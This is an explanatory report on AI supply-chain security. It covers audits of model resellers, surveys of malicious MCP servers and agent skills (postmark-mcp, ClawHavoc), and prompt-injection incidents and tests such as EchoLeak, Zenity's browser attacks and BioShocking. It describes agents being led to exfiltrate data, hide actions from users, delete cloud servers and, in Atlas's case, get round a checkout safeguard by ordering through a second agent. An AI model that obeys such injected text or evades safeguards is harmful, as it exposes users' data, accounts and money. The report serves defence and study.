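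Two sets of official answers, collected on different days, produced no flags in 1,000 simulations for either model. This suggests that ordinary variation rarely causes false alarms, but the simulations didn't cover a reseller that uses the right model with different instructions.

### Refusals and added instructions

A reseller that serves the advertised model might still fail an accuracy test if it tells the model to decline questions it cannot answer. Wu and colleagues gave models this instruction in an early pilot. Opus 5 got 6 of 40 questions right with the instruction and 20 of 40 after they removed it, though they caution that the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

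Refusals explain at least two of the flags. One full-price service was no longer flagged when the researchers stopped counting refusals as wrong answers. In the second round, a cheap service refused 29 of 135 harmless requests to Opus 5, while the official endpoint refused one. When the researchers excluded refusals, the service's accuracy no longer differed significantly from the official endpoint's. Whatever the cause, its customers got far more refusals than they would have from the official endpoint.

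At another full-price service, the model sold as Opus 5 answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 97% for Opus 5 accessed officially. The gap remained regardless of how the researchers treated refusals. But the answers mentioned disabled tools, and the service seemed to add a coding application's instructions to each request. Those instructions could have lowered the score even if the model was Opus 5.

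### Extra tokens and forbidden tool calls

Token counts provide more evidence of added instructions. For one short question to Astra, the official API counted 36 input tokens, while three services reported about 4,400. In all, five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. They listed most of the extra tokens as cached input, which is text that a provider has already processed and charges less for. A long system prompt attached to every request would produce this pattern, but a reseller could also invent the numbers.

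All five services received accuracy flags in both rounds. Hidden instructions that lengthened the requests and changed the answers could explain this. These instructions might come from access meant for a particular application, which may include that application's system prompt. Zhang and colleagues' service E labelled some of its routes as reverse-engineered or web-based, so some resellers obtain answers in ways other than through the ordinary API.

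Customers can pay for the extra text. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six services, and each charged exactly what its own token counts and listed prices implied, so a customer who compared the bill with the price list would have found nothing wrong. Only one of the six was among the five with the large surpluses. At that service, cached input made up about 17% of the $1.20 bill for the second round of tests, even though the questions were short.

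Lin and colleagues checked gateways' bills using the token counts that the gateways reported. For GPT-4o, eight of the 10 gateways charged the expected amount for those counts, one charged 7.6% too much and one charged 62.8% too much. Any of the eight could still have inflated its counts, which this check would not detect.

Four of the services Wu and colleagues tested returned tool calls when the request had explicitly forbidden them. One service made 24 of the 30 calls, and all 30 named a dummy tool that did nothing. A fifth service returned two web-search calls although the request had offered no tools. Neither the official endpoints nor any service in the second round returned either kind of call.

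These calls were harmless and the researchers did not run them. They could have come from a reseller that ignored the restriction, a supplier further along the chain or a fault in converting between formats. But an application that relies on the restriction and automatically runs every tool call it receives could take an action its developer had ruled out. It is safer for the application to check every call against its own permissions.

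### Why the audit found no injected code

Wu and colleagues confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses, whereas Liu and colleagues found that 2.1% of routers injected it. These results are easier to reconcile than they look, because the relevant sample size is the number of services screened, not the number of responses. An operator either injects code or does not, so 50 responses from one honest service reveal no more about other operators than one response would.

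If Liu and colleagues' rate of 2.1% applied, a random sample of 20 services would contain none that injected code about 65% of the time (0.979²⁰). The first-round screening covered only 19 of the 20 services, which raises the figure to 67%. Finding none was therefore the most likely outcome even at that rate. A sample would need about 142 services to have a 95% chance of including at least one that injected code.

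The result does rule out very high rates among services like these. If more than about 15% of them had injected code into ordinary responses, a random sample of 19 would have had less than a 5% chance of missing them all. Even this limit assumes that the researchers' requests, which involved no agent or credentials, would have triggered the injection.

All 20 of these services charged for access, whereas most of Liu and colleagues' routers were free, so neither study can establish how common injection is among paid services.

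### Consequences for published research

Zhang and colleagues found the addresses of the 17 shadow APIs they studied in the code of 187 research papers, including 116 accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Work associated with the most widely used service had more than 5,900 citations by December 2025. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some proprietary models is restricted.

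Among papers accepted by two leading AI conferences in 2024, the researchers identified 92 projects that had public code and used a language model's API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one shadow API. This starting sample better indicates how common the practice is than the figure of 187, because the researchers found many of those papers by searching for addresses they already knew.

These numbers don't show that any particular result is wrong. A service's address in a paper's code doesn't prove that every published figure came through that service, and an audit from late 2025 can't establish which model the service was using when the authors ran their experiments. Authors and readers often have no way to find out which model was used. If a paper attributes a result to GPT-5 and the service has since closed, a researcher who repeats the experiment on the official endpoint may get a different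 answer and be unable to tell why.

The effect of substituting a model also depends on the kind of study. A comparison of two prompts might still be valid if both went to the same substitute, but a claim about a named model's accuracy or safety would not be, because it is about that specific model. Sending only some requests to the substitute is worse for both kinds of study, since one prompt might reach the real model more often than the other.

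Zhang and colleagues withheld the papers' titles and authors' names, and do not accuse anyone of misconduct. When most of these papers were written, few researchers knew of the risk and no rule required them to check. Zhang's team has been notifying the authors and suggesting that they check the service or rerun the affected experiments. In an illustrative scenario where 30% of the papers needed experiments rerun, the team estimated the direct cost at $115,000 to $140,000, mostly for researchers' time.

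They recommend using official access wherever possible. Researchers who can't should test the service before collecting data, repeat a few of the checks during the experiment, and publish the service's address, the dates and the raw responses. The checks need repeating because a service can change within weeks, as the full-price service did in Wu and colleagues' second round. Some resellers now display badges saying that their models have passed verification, but a badge is at most evidence of a past test. Proving which model produced a given answer would require cryptographic or hardware evidence, which ordinary reseller APIs do not supply.

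## Surveys of plugin and skill registries and the malicious entries found in them

A plugin usually changes what a model reads and what it can do, rather than replacing the model as a dishonest reseller does. Most people find plugins through public registries, where developers list their work. Several research teams have downloaded whole registries to look for harmful entries.

### How a plugin's text and code reach the model

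Most current plugins are MCP servers or skills. An MCP server can run on the user's computer or on the developer's. A skill is a folder of instructions built around a file called SKILL.md, sometimes with scripts attached.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) examined how applications such as Cursor and Claude Desktop handle the tool descriptions that enter the conversation. The model chooses a tool by comparing the descriptions of all the available tools, so a misleading description can also affect how it uses other developers' tools. None of the four applications tested independently checked the model's choice. In one test, where two servers each had a tool called "send_email", the model picked one and Cursor ran the other.

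In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain that a skill's SKILL.md file tells the agent when to use the skill and gives a command with blanks in it. The agent fills the blanks with words from the user's request or from whatever it is reading. The harness then runs the command with the user's permissions, and the model reads the output as information. In the registry they studied, only 44.3% of skills contained code, and the rest consisted entirely of instructions in ordinary language.

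A plugin can therefore do the same harm through code or through text, as two email plugins show. The first, postmark-mcp, was an MCP server on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages. It let agents send email through the Postmark service, although Postmark had not published it. Early versions worked as described, but an update in September 2025 added code that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address. The agent still received an ordinary confirmation, so neither it nor the user had any reason to notice. The package disappeared from npm after Koi exposed it, but people who had already installed it still had the malicious code.

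The second was a skill that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. Its instructions were for the agent to add an outside address to the blind-copy field and hide this from the user. A scanner that looks for malicious programs would find little in such a file. An agent may follow the instructions even though a person who read them would probably object.

### Who checked the entries

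OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023 and reviewed them before listing them in its store. In 2024 it replaced them with custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and connections to outside services. OpenAI checked these using both automated and human review. Plugins and custom GPTs both ran on servers, so a bad one could misuse whatever ChatGPT sent it but could not open files on the user's computer. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 755,297 custom GPTs, which found 2,051 that broke OpenAI's rules, for example by leaking private information or producing harmful content.

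Anthropic released MCP as an open standard in November 2024. Anyone could publish a server, and no single company controlled the listings. Four of the six registries that Li and Gao studied mainly link to code kept elsewhere, usually on GitHub. Li and Gao found 212 cases in which the developer had deleted a GitHub account and 304 in which the developer had changed the account's name. In all of these cases, the old name was available, so an attacker could register it and put a different server behind a listing that users already trusted.

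Names don't help users much either. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in a prefix or suffix such as "-mcp". In 80.6% of these groups, the packages came from different developers.

Anthropic added skills to Claude Code in October 2025, and community websites soon began indexing them from GitHub without vetting them. One such site, SkillsMP, listed 73,193 skills in January 2026. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) puts the number at more than 700,000 in May. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) analysed 1.43 million SkillsMP entries, few of which can have been read carefully.

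### ClawHavoc

The best-known attack on a skill registry hit ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular as a personal assistant in early 2026. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish skills on ClawHub.

Secure Blink dates the first wave, of at least 14 malicious skills, to 27–29 January. By 1 February there were more than 230 malicious packages across ClawHub and GitHub. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, then searched the registry using his OpenClaw agent, Alex, in whose voice Koi (2026) wrote its report. According to SC Media, this audit covered all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the time and found 341 malicious ones. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) notes that 335 of these seemed to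 belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube tools and other small utilities. According to CyberMaterial, their deceptive installation requirements led users to install data-stealing software, Atomic Stealer on Macs and keyloggers on Windows. This was familiar malware distributed in a new way. Unit 42 reports that Trend Micro separately confirmed the Mac malware, so the finding doesn't rest only on Koi and its agent.

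OpenClaw's creator responded within days by letting users report suspicious skills. Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026) also describes a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines. Malicious uploads continued, and on 16 February Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824, in a registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

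Published estimates of how much of ClawHub was malicious vary widely, partly because the registry was growing so quickly. Koi's figure fell from 11.9% in its first count to less than 8% in its second, although the number of malicious skills had more than doubled. Unit 42 cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security company, that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first few weeks were malicious. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". That would imply a registry of about 4,000 skills, but ClawHub was already larger than that when Koi's count of malicious skills reached 824. Cisco's percentage probably comes from dividing a later count of malicious skills by an earlier count of all skills.

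VPNCentral reports the highest total, 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, based on data from the Chinese security team Antiy CERT. One account uploaded 677 of them. Antiy may have counted packages that ClawHub had already removed.

All these percentages mostly depend on how many malicious entries a few uploaders published. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or about 0.2%.

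### What the surveys counted

Academic surveys have used larger samples and looked for different things. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub after its rapid growth in the spring. The table lists it alongside the other large surveys.

| Survey | Sample | Method | Flagged | Checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gao | 67,057 MCP servers in six registries | Automated search of code and tool descriptions in four of the registries | 833 servers with vulnerable code; 18 with suspicious descriptions | 37 of 41 vulnerable servers confirmed; most suspicious descriptions were demonstrations |
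| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two indexes, January 2026 | Pattern search and a language model, then test runs | 4,287 skills | 157 malicious |
| Li, Guo and colleagues | 48,682 ClawHub skills, March 2026 | Automated search for honest authors' mistakes | 3,428 cases from the four main detectors | 315 skills with exploitable code; 22 that leaked credentials |
| Xiong and Zhang | 65,175 ClawHub skills, June 2026 | Results of three scanners | 24,148 skills flagged by at least one | 69 of 180 deserved a warning |
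| Jia and colleagues | 1.43 million skills from SkillsMP | Tracing what each skill depends on | 194 skills linked to a publicly reported malicious one | Selected cases |

Li and Gao's 833 servers had exploitable flaws, but those flaws don't show that their developers were malicious. Even the 18 suspicious descriptions contained little sign of real attacks. Most belonged to servers built to demonstrate the problem, and five came from developers who told the model to use another tool without realising the model might pick the wrong one.

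Liu, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested routers, provide the best evidence of deliberate abuse. They ran all 4,287 flagged skills in isolated containers with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers reviewed each of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the whole sample. Most of the others were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers. The registries' maintainers later removed all 157 malicious skills.

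One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, across 15 industries including finance and healthcare. All of them included an identically worded promise that users' credentials would stay private, along with instructions to download and run a program from an outside server. Another skill redirected the agent's requests for Claude through a malicious outside router and replaced the model with a different one.

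SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of the malicious elements found, and separate code files contained only 8.5%. An instruction file can contain commands to run, so this doesn't mean that most of the attacks worked by persuading the model. Attempts to manipulate or secretly instruct the agent, or to make it leak data, made up about a third of the total.

The 0.16% figure is a minimum. Each test run lasted no more than 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer to act would have passed. When the researchers examined 413 of the unconfirmed skills, they classified 93.2% as containing dormant triggers, which they call malware in one place and potential threats in another. If that share held for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, about 4% of the sample would be suspect. But nobody saw these skills do anything harmful, and the label is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding that most of the skills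 they rejected after a suspicious run were benign.

Unintentional flaws are also hard to count. Li, Guo and colleagues found that 49.6% of the skills whose software dependencies they could identify relied on a version with a publicly known flaw. Their scan for these flaws covered only 3,188 skills, less than 7% of the registry. The agent's input could reach the vulnerable part of the dependency in just 3.0% of the affected skills. The 315 skills whose own code was exploitable are a smaller but more serious group. The researchers tried to exploit 22 of these flaws in a sandbox and succeeded with 21. Such a skill becomes dangerous when it handles hostile content from elsewhere, even though its author meant no harm.

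*Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 MCP servers reachable over the internet, most of which lacked OAuth, a standard way to control who can connect.

### Plugins that affect other plugins

Someone who reads a skill's instructions before installing it may still miss other skills that it brings in. Jia and colleagues traced these dependencies and found 194 skills linked to a publicly reported malicious skill. Of these, 26 were linked only indirectly, through another skill they used. The paper reports this as 13.4% of skills, but the percentage is of those 194, which make up about 0.01% of the sample.

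The study is more useful for showing how long malicious entries last. It found copies of two known malicious ClawHub skills in someone else's GitHub repository, where other skills could still depend on them, and a skill that still referred to postmark-mcp in 2026. Removing an entry from a registry leaves copies elsewhere in place, and these are hard to track because 58.73% of the skills shared a name with at least one other.

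One plugin can also interfere with another without any declared connection between them. In *Les Dissonances*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li, Cui and colleagues tested whether a malicious tool could insert itself into a task meant for a legitimate one. They described their tools as helping with the legitimate tool's input or output, so the agent called them just before or after it. The malicious tool could then collect or change the data passing through. For example, a tool called before a video search could alter the search terms so that the user saw misleading results about a politician.

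The researchers tried this on 66 real tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular kits for building agents. At least 75% were susceptible to having the agent's work diverted. Among those, the malicious tool could take data in 72% of cases and corrupt it in 68%. The 66 tools were the targets, and the researchers wrote the malicious tools themselves. The 75% therefore measures how exposed ordinary tools are and cannot be compared with the share of malicious entries in a registry.

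### Why scanners disagree

By June 2026 almost every ClawHub skill had results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that searched for suspicious patterns without running the skill, and VirusTotal. All three had given a definite result for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. The language-model scanner flagged 15,874 that the other two passed.

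The scanners examine different things. Antivirus engines mainly look for known malware, so they may find nothing in a page of English instructions. A pattern search can find a command that downloads and runs a program but can't determine whether the program is legitimate. A language model can judge whether a skill's instructions fit its stated purpose, but it may flag anything that handles passwords.

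"Flagged" also includes skills labelled suspicious, which far outnumber those labelled malicious. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

Counts of skills that expose credentials differ, and much of the gap may come from how exposure is defined. Digital Applied reports that the security company Snyk found exposed credentials in 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7.1%, counting credentials that reached the model's context in any way. Li, Guo and colleagues counted only skills that printed a real secret where the model would read it, and confirmed 22 in the whole of ClawHub. Only 5.1% of their scanner's alerts remained after they excluded masked passwords and mere variable names.

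In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested six scanners on 5,727 real tools to which they had added malicious code, and on 1,147 repositories of tools they treated as harmless. The table averages the results across 13 kinds of malicious behaviour and across all the harmless repositories.

| Scanner | Malicious tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 99.7% | 0% |
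| Cisco MCP Scanner | 63% | 0.6% |
| Semgrep | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 63% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 14% | 63% |
| Any of the six | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal produced no false positives because it flagged almost nothing. All six scanners together caught most of the malicious tools, but blocking everything they flagged would also remove two-thirds of a registry's legitimate entries.

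Some of the successful detections may also be accidental. Bandit, which looks for insecure code, missed all 100 simple tools that encrypted the user's files, but only 31% of the real tools in which the researchers hid similar code. It was probably flagging something in the original tools, since it also flags most harmless repositories.

### What false alarms do to a headline figure

Xiong and Zhang had two people judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. This gave them error rates for each ClawHub scanner. If *p* is the share of skills that deserve a warning, *s* the share of those that a scanner catches and *f* the share of harmless skills that it wrongly flags, then:

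share flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills and 100 of them deserve a warning. With the published rates, the three scanners would produce these results:

| Scanner | *s* | *f* | Correct warnings | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 61 | 1,853 | 3.2% |
| Pattern search | 21.7% | 4.6% | 22 | 457 | 4.5% |
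| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 25 | 1,531 | 1.6% |

The language-model scanner would flag 1,914 skills, and a news report could truthfully say that it had flagged 19% of the registry, even though only 1% of the skills would deserve a warning. If none of them did, the scanner would still flag almost 19%.

In Xiong and Zhang's test, 67% of the language-model scanner's warnings were correct. The scanner in the example is just as accurate, but only one in a hundred of the skills it checks deserves a warning, compared with nearly two in five in their test pool. The same caution applies to the 99.6% precision that Liu, Chen and colleagues report for their method. They measured it on a set that was half malicious, and they drew the harmless half from skills that had raised no suspicion.

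These error rates can't be used to correct the figures for ClawHub as a whole. VirusTotal flagged less than 8% of ClawHub's skills, but with a false alarm rate of 15.5%, it would have flagged more than that even if every skill were harmless. Xiong and Zhang's pool of 276 skills must therefore differ from the rest of the registry, and they limit their conclusions to the pool. Their reviewers also judged whether a skill needed a closer look, which is a lower bar than whether it was malicious.

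Liu, Chen and colleagues note that Cisco's Skill Scanner, which searches for text patterns, rated 10.7% of skills as critical. They calculate that at most 1.1% of its alerts were correct. The scanner had flagged examples in documentation as real passwords and routine clean-up commands as attacks.

Even among the skills in Xiong and Zhang's pool that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24% deserved a warning. The evidence for other safeguards is also thin. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 pairings of an attack with a proposed safeguard, of which researchers had directly tested only 278.

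### Reviewed and open registries

None of these surveys applied the same test to a registry that reviews its entries and one that doesn't, so the benefit of review has to be inferred from weaker comparisons.

Li and Gao report a vulnerable-server rate of 4.44% on the index mcp.so and 1.2% on another, MCP Store, and suggest that MCP Store may vet its entries better. But they seem to have divided the number of vulnerable servers by the number of tools, which would make a registry look safer if its servers had more tools each. MCP Store also had 155 of the 304 listings that an attacker could take over through a renamed account, more than any other registry they checked, which makes careful vetting seem unlikely.

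Comparing the rates of malicious entries in different registries can easily mislead, as the two skill indexes in Liu, Chen and colleagues' survey show. SkillsMP had 136 malicious skills among 73,193, a rate of 0.19%, and skills.rest had 21 among 25,187, or 0.08%. Neither index vetted its entries. The publisher of the 85 brand imitations was on SkillsMP, and without that publisher's skills the rate there drops to 0.07%.

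A survey of custom GPTs, which OpenAI reviewed, found a violation rate of about 0.27%. This is higher than the rate of confirmed malicious skills in the two unvetted indexes, but the survey counted any breach of OpenAI's rules, including harmful content that the user had asked for. The rate is therefore weak evidence about whether review kept out attackers.

ClawHub added automated checks after ClawHavoc, and by June 99.51% of its listings displayed a result from at least one. Xiong and Zhang found much less evidence of human attention, as 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills they could read, 85.06% mentioned a sensitive capability such as running commands or using the network. Most useful skills need such capabilities, so a registry can't simply reject every skill that mentions one.

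Like Urban VPN Proxy, postmark-mcp became harmful only through an update, so even a perfectly accurate review before publication would have passed it. A registry would have to examine every new version to catch such a change.

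## Tests and incidents of prompt injection through connected services

A plugin that works as its developer intended can still bring a hostile instruction into a conversation, because it passes on text that other people wrote. Suppose a tenant's assistant searches the mailbox for the lease and also retrieves a message from a stranger. If that message includes a sentence addressed to the assistant, the model may act on it. This is called indirect prompt injection. In direct injection, the user types the hostile text.

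An attacker may only need to send an email or publish a web page. The attack doesn't require a malicious browser extension or agent plugin.

### Why a model can mistake an email for an instruction

The harness gives the model a single sequence of text containing the system prompt, the user's request and any tool results. The harness can label a passage as the contents of an email, and providers train models to give such passages less authority. But the label is also text in that sequence, and a trained model can still give the passage too much authority.

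Databases have a similar problem with SQL injection, but programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that prompts can't be checked as strictly because ordinary language has no fixed structure.

A strict separation would also make the agent useless for some tasks. A programmer who asks an agent to install software wants it to follow the setup instructions in the project's README file. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 500 real README files with added instructions to send private files to an outsider. A commercial agent with control of a computer sent the files in up to 85% of tests. The hostile steps looked like the setup steps around them, which the user had asked the agent to follow.

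An injected instruction is most dangerous when the agent has private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. An agent without private data has little to leak, and an attacker has no way to reach one that never reads outsiders' text. An agent that can't send anything out could still delete a file or give a misleading answer, but it couldn't hand over the user's documents.

An email assistant can usually read a mailbox full of private data as soon as the user connects it. Anyone who knows the address can write to that mailbox, and the assistant may be able to send replies. Removing its ability to send email doesn't necessarily prevent data from leaking, because opening a web page or loading an image also sends a request to an outside server, and that request can carry data.

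### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's confidential data. When an employee later asked Copilot a work-related question, it could retrieve the attacker's email along with the relevant documents, follow the email's instructions and put private information into its answer. The chat window then sent that information to the attacker's server while displaying the answer.

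The employee had to use Copilot, but did not have to open the email or click anything. The attack got past three Microsoft defences: a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a browser rule to limit which sites the chat window could contact. It got around the browser rule by using a Microsoft service that the rule allowed.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft gave the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral say Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications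 in some situations. Blocking these messages makes Copilot safer but less useful to someone whose work depends on email from customers.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to take data from an AI product in ordinary use. But researchers did this while testing the product, and Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft was well placed to look for signs of an attack because it runs the servers involved. A victim would have found an attack much harder to detect, because the leak would have looked like a broken link or image.

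Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that investigates a question and writes a report. If a user had connected it to Gmail, an email with hidden instructions could make it search the inbox for sensitive information and send out what it found. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network might have seen nothing. The researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there is no evidence of a public campaign against real victims.

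### Zenity's attacks on five agentic browsers

An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type in the user's logged-in accounts. On 3 March 2026 Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, disclosed a group of attacks it calls PleaseFix, starting with attacks on Perplexity's Comet browser. In August it presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference. The table lists the main results from Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*.

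| Product | Where the hostile content was | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | An email in an inbox the user asked it to summarise | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| Perplexity Comet | A calendar invitation the user asked it to accept | Sent out local files and took over the user's account with 1Password, a password manager |
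| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a social media post | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp |
| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted servers in the user's AWS account |
| Copilot in Edge | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the user's real browsing history |

In another test, Atlas put goods in the user's Amazon basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. A safeguard stopped Atlas from checking out, so it asked Amazon's own shopping assistant to place the order. The safeguard did not cover purchases made through a second agent.

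Zenity says that planting the false history entries takes one click, which either the user or the agent can make, so Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* goes slightly too far in reporting that victims never clicked anything. Zenity doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often they failed, so its results show how much an attacker could do with each product but can't be used to compare how easily each one fails. Neither Zenity nor Notebookcheck identifies any real victims.

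Zenity told all five companies about its findings before the conference. Some released patches, while others declined to and described the behaviour as intended. Notebookcheck does not name those that refused. OpenAI had scheduled Atlas to shut down on 9 August, within days of the presentation.

Perplexity blocked Comet's agent from opening files on the user's computer, but Zenity found two ways around the block and reported those as well. Earlier, in August 2025, the browser company Brave had found that text hidden in Reddit posts could make Comet open a user's Gmail and begin resetting a password. Edwards (2025), in *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns*, reports that Perplexity tried to fix this but Brave found a way around the fix.

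Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury partly agrees with the companies that refused. In the summary of his conference talk *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) calls these browsers' broad powers "design choices, not vulnerabilities" and says that safety training is their main protection. He thinks this makes the problem worse, because a company can patch a coding mistake without changing what its product is for.

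### BioShocking

Companies train models to refuse to leak passwords, but this training works only if the model detects that it is leaking a real one. In mid-2026 LayerX published a test, BioShocking, in which a web page led agents to treat their task as a game. The page presented a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which taught the agents that the usual rules didn't apply. The last step was to copy login credentials from the user's private GitHub repository and submit them.

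LayerX tried this on five browsers and one extension, and all six agents handed over the credentials. The credentials were in a file LayerX had prepared for the test, and the user had asked each agent to solve the puzzle. A real attacker would have to get the user to make a similar request or lead the agent to the page some other way. LayerX does not describe any real attacks.

| Product | Date of LayerX's report | Company's response, according to LayerX |
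|---|---|---|
| Comet (Perplexity) | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored the report |
| ChatGPT Atlas (OpenAI) | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude in Chrome (Anthropic) | 26 January 2026 | Released a patch that failed |

LayerX sent these reports months before publishing, so the results mostly describe older versions of the products. One success against each product also shows only that all six could fail, not how often, so an agent that fails every time would have the same result as one that fails once in a hundred attempts.

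LayerX recommended that agents ask the user before copying data from a logged-in account. This could have stopped the attack even if the model still mistook it for a game, because the user would have known that a puzzle shouldn't need their work password.

### How the published rates have changed

Testers run many attacks and report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets, whether the attacker can learn from failed tries, and which safeguards outside the model are switched on. Two tests of the same model can therefore produce very different rates.

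Anthropic published its first prompt injection success rates for Claude for Chrome in August 2025, when it released the extension to 1,000 subscribers. The company ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards. In one case, an email caused Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

With safeguards such as limits on which sites Claude could visit and confirmation prompts before risky actions, the attack success rate fell to 11.2% when Claude was working autonomously. On a smaller set of four attacks designed for browsers, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero. Simon Willison, the researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", called the remaining 11.2% "catastrophic".

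By November 2025 Anthropic had improved both the model and the safeguards. It tested them with an adaptive attacker, a program that Anthropic describes as trying and combining many techniques already known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that the attacks succeeded 1% of the time, which it says is still a meaningful risk. The August test used a different attacker, so the fall from 11.2% to 1% does not measure the improvement exactly, but the improvement is more impressive because an adaptive attacker should be harder to resist.

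The table gives three of Anthropic's results for which there are figures both with and without additional protection.

| Model and date | Task | Attempts | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Browsing | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer through its screen | 200, counting any success | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Browsing | About 1,100 in total | 2.64% | 0% |

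The Opus 4.6 figures look much worse mainly because the attacker had 200 attempts. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model, even without safeguards, according to the technology news site VentureBeat.

The figures for Fable 5.1 come from *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card in which Anthropic reports the model's safety tests. The review mentions 29 successful browser attacks, which implies about 1,100 attempts at a success rate of 2.64%. Auto mode, which automatically checks the agent's actions, reduced the rate to zero. Results also improved in the coding and computer-use tests, which used attackers that adapted to the model's defences. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also calls the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark of indirect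 injection.

Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 worked on an older model. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity, and when one is triggered, a weaker model takes over the conversation. In the browser test, 21 of the 29 successes were against this replacement, which was Claude Opus 4.8 in 20 cases. In the coding test, all the successes were against the replacement. The classifiers had therefore made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. The review suggests letting users turn off the replacement or use a more robust model instead.

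### Figures from OpenAI and outside testers

OpenAI reports much better results against direct injection than against indirect injection, where the attack is in something the model reads, such as a PDF, a web page or an email attachment. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article by the German IT company ctsd, reports that the model's defence succeeded against 99.99% of direct attacks but failed in 8.5% of indirect tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the same 99.99% for GPT-6 Sol in October, and a failure rate of 2.87% against indirect attacks. The indirect figures are the relevant ones for an agent connected to someone's mailbox.

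The measured success rate of prompt injection against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released before Fable 5.1, depends heavily on the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. The same article gives 2.0% on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, where attackers had 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. ctsd gives Opus 5 a failure rate of 4.8% in its comparison with Astra. All three figures could be correct, because they come from different attacks under different conditions. A buyer who compared the zero for Opus 5 with the 8.5% for Astra would greatly overestimate the difference.

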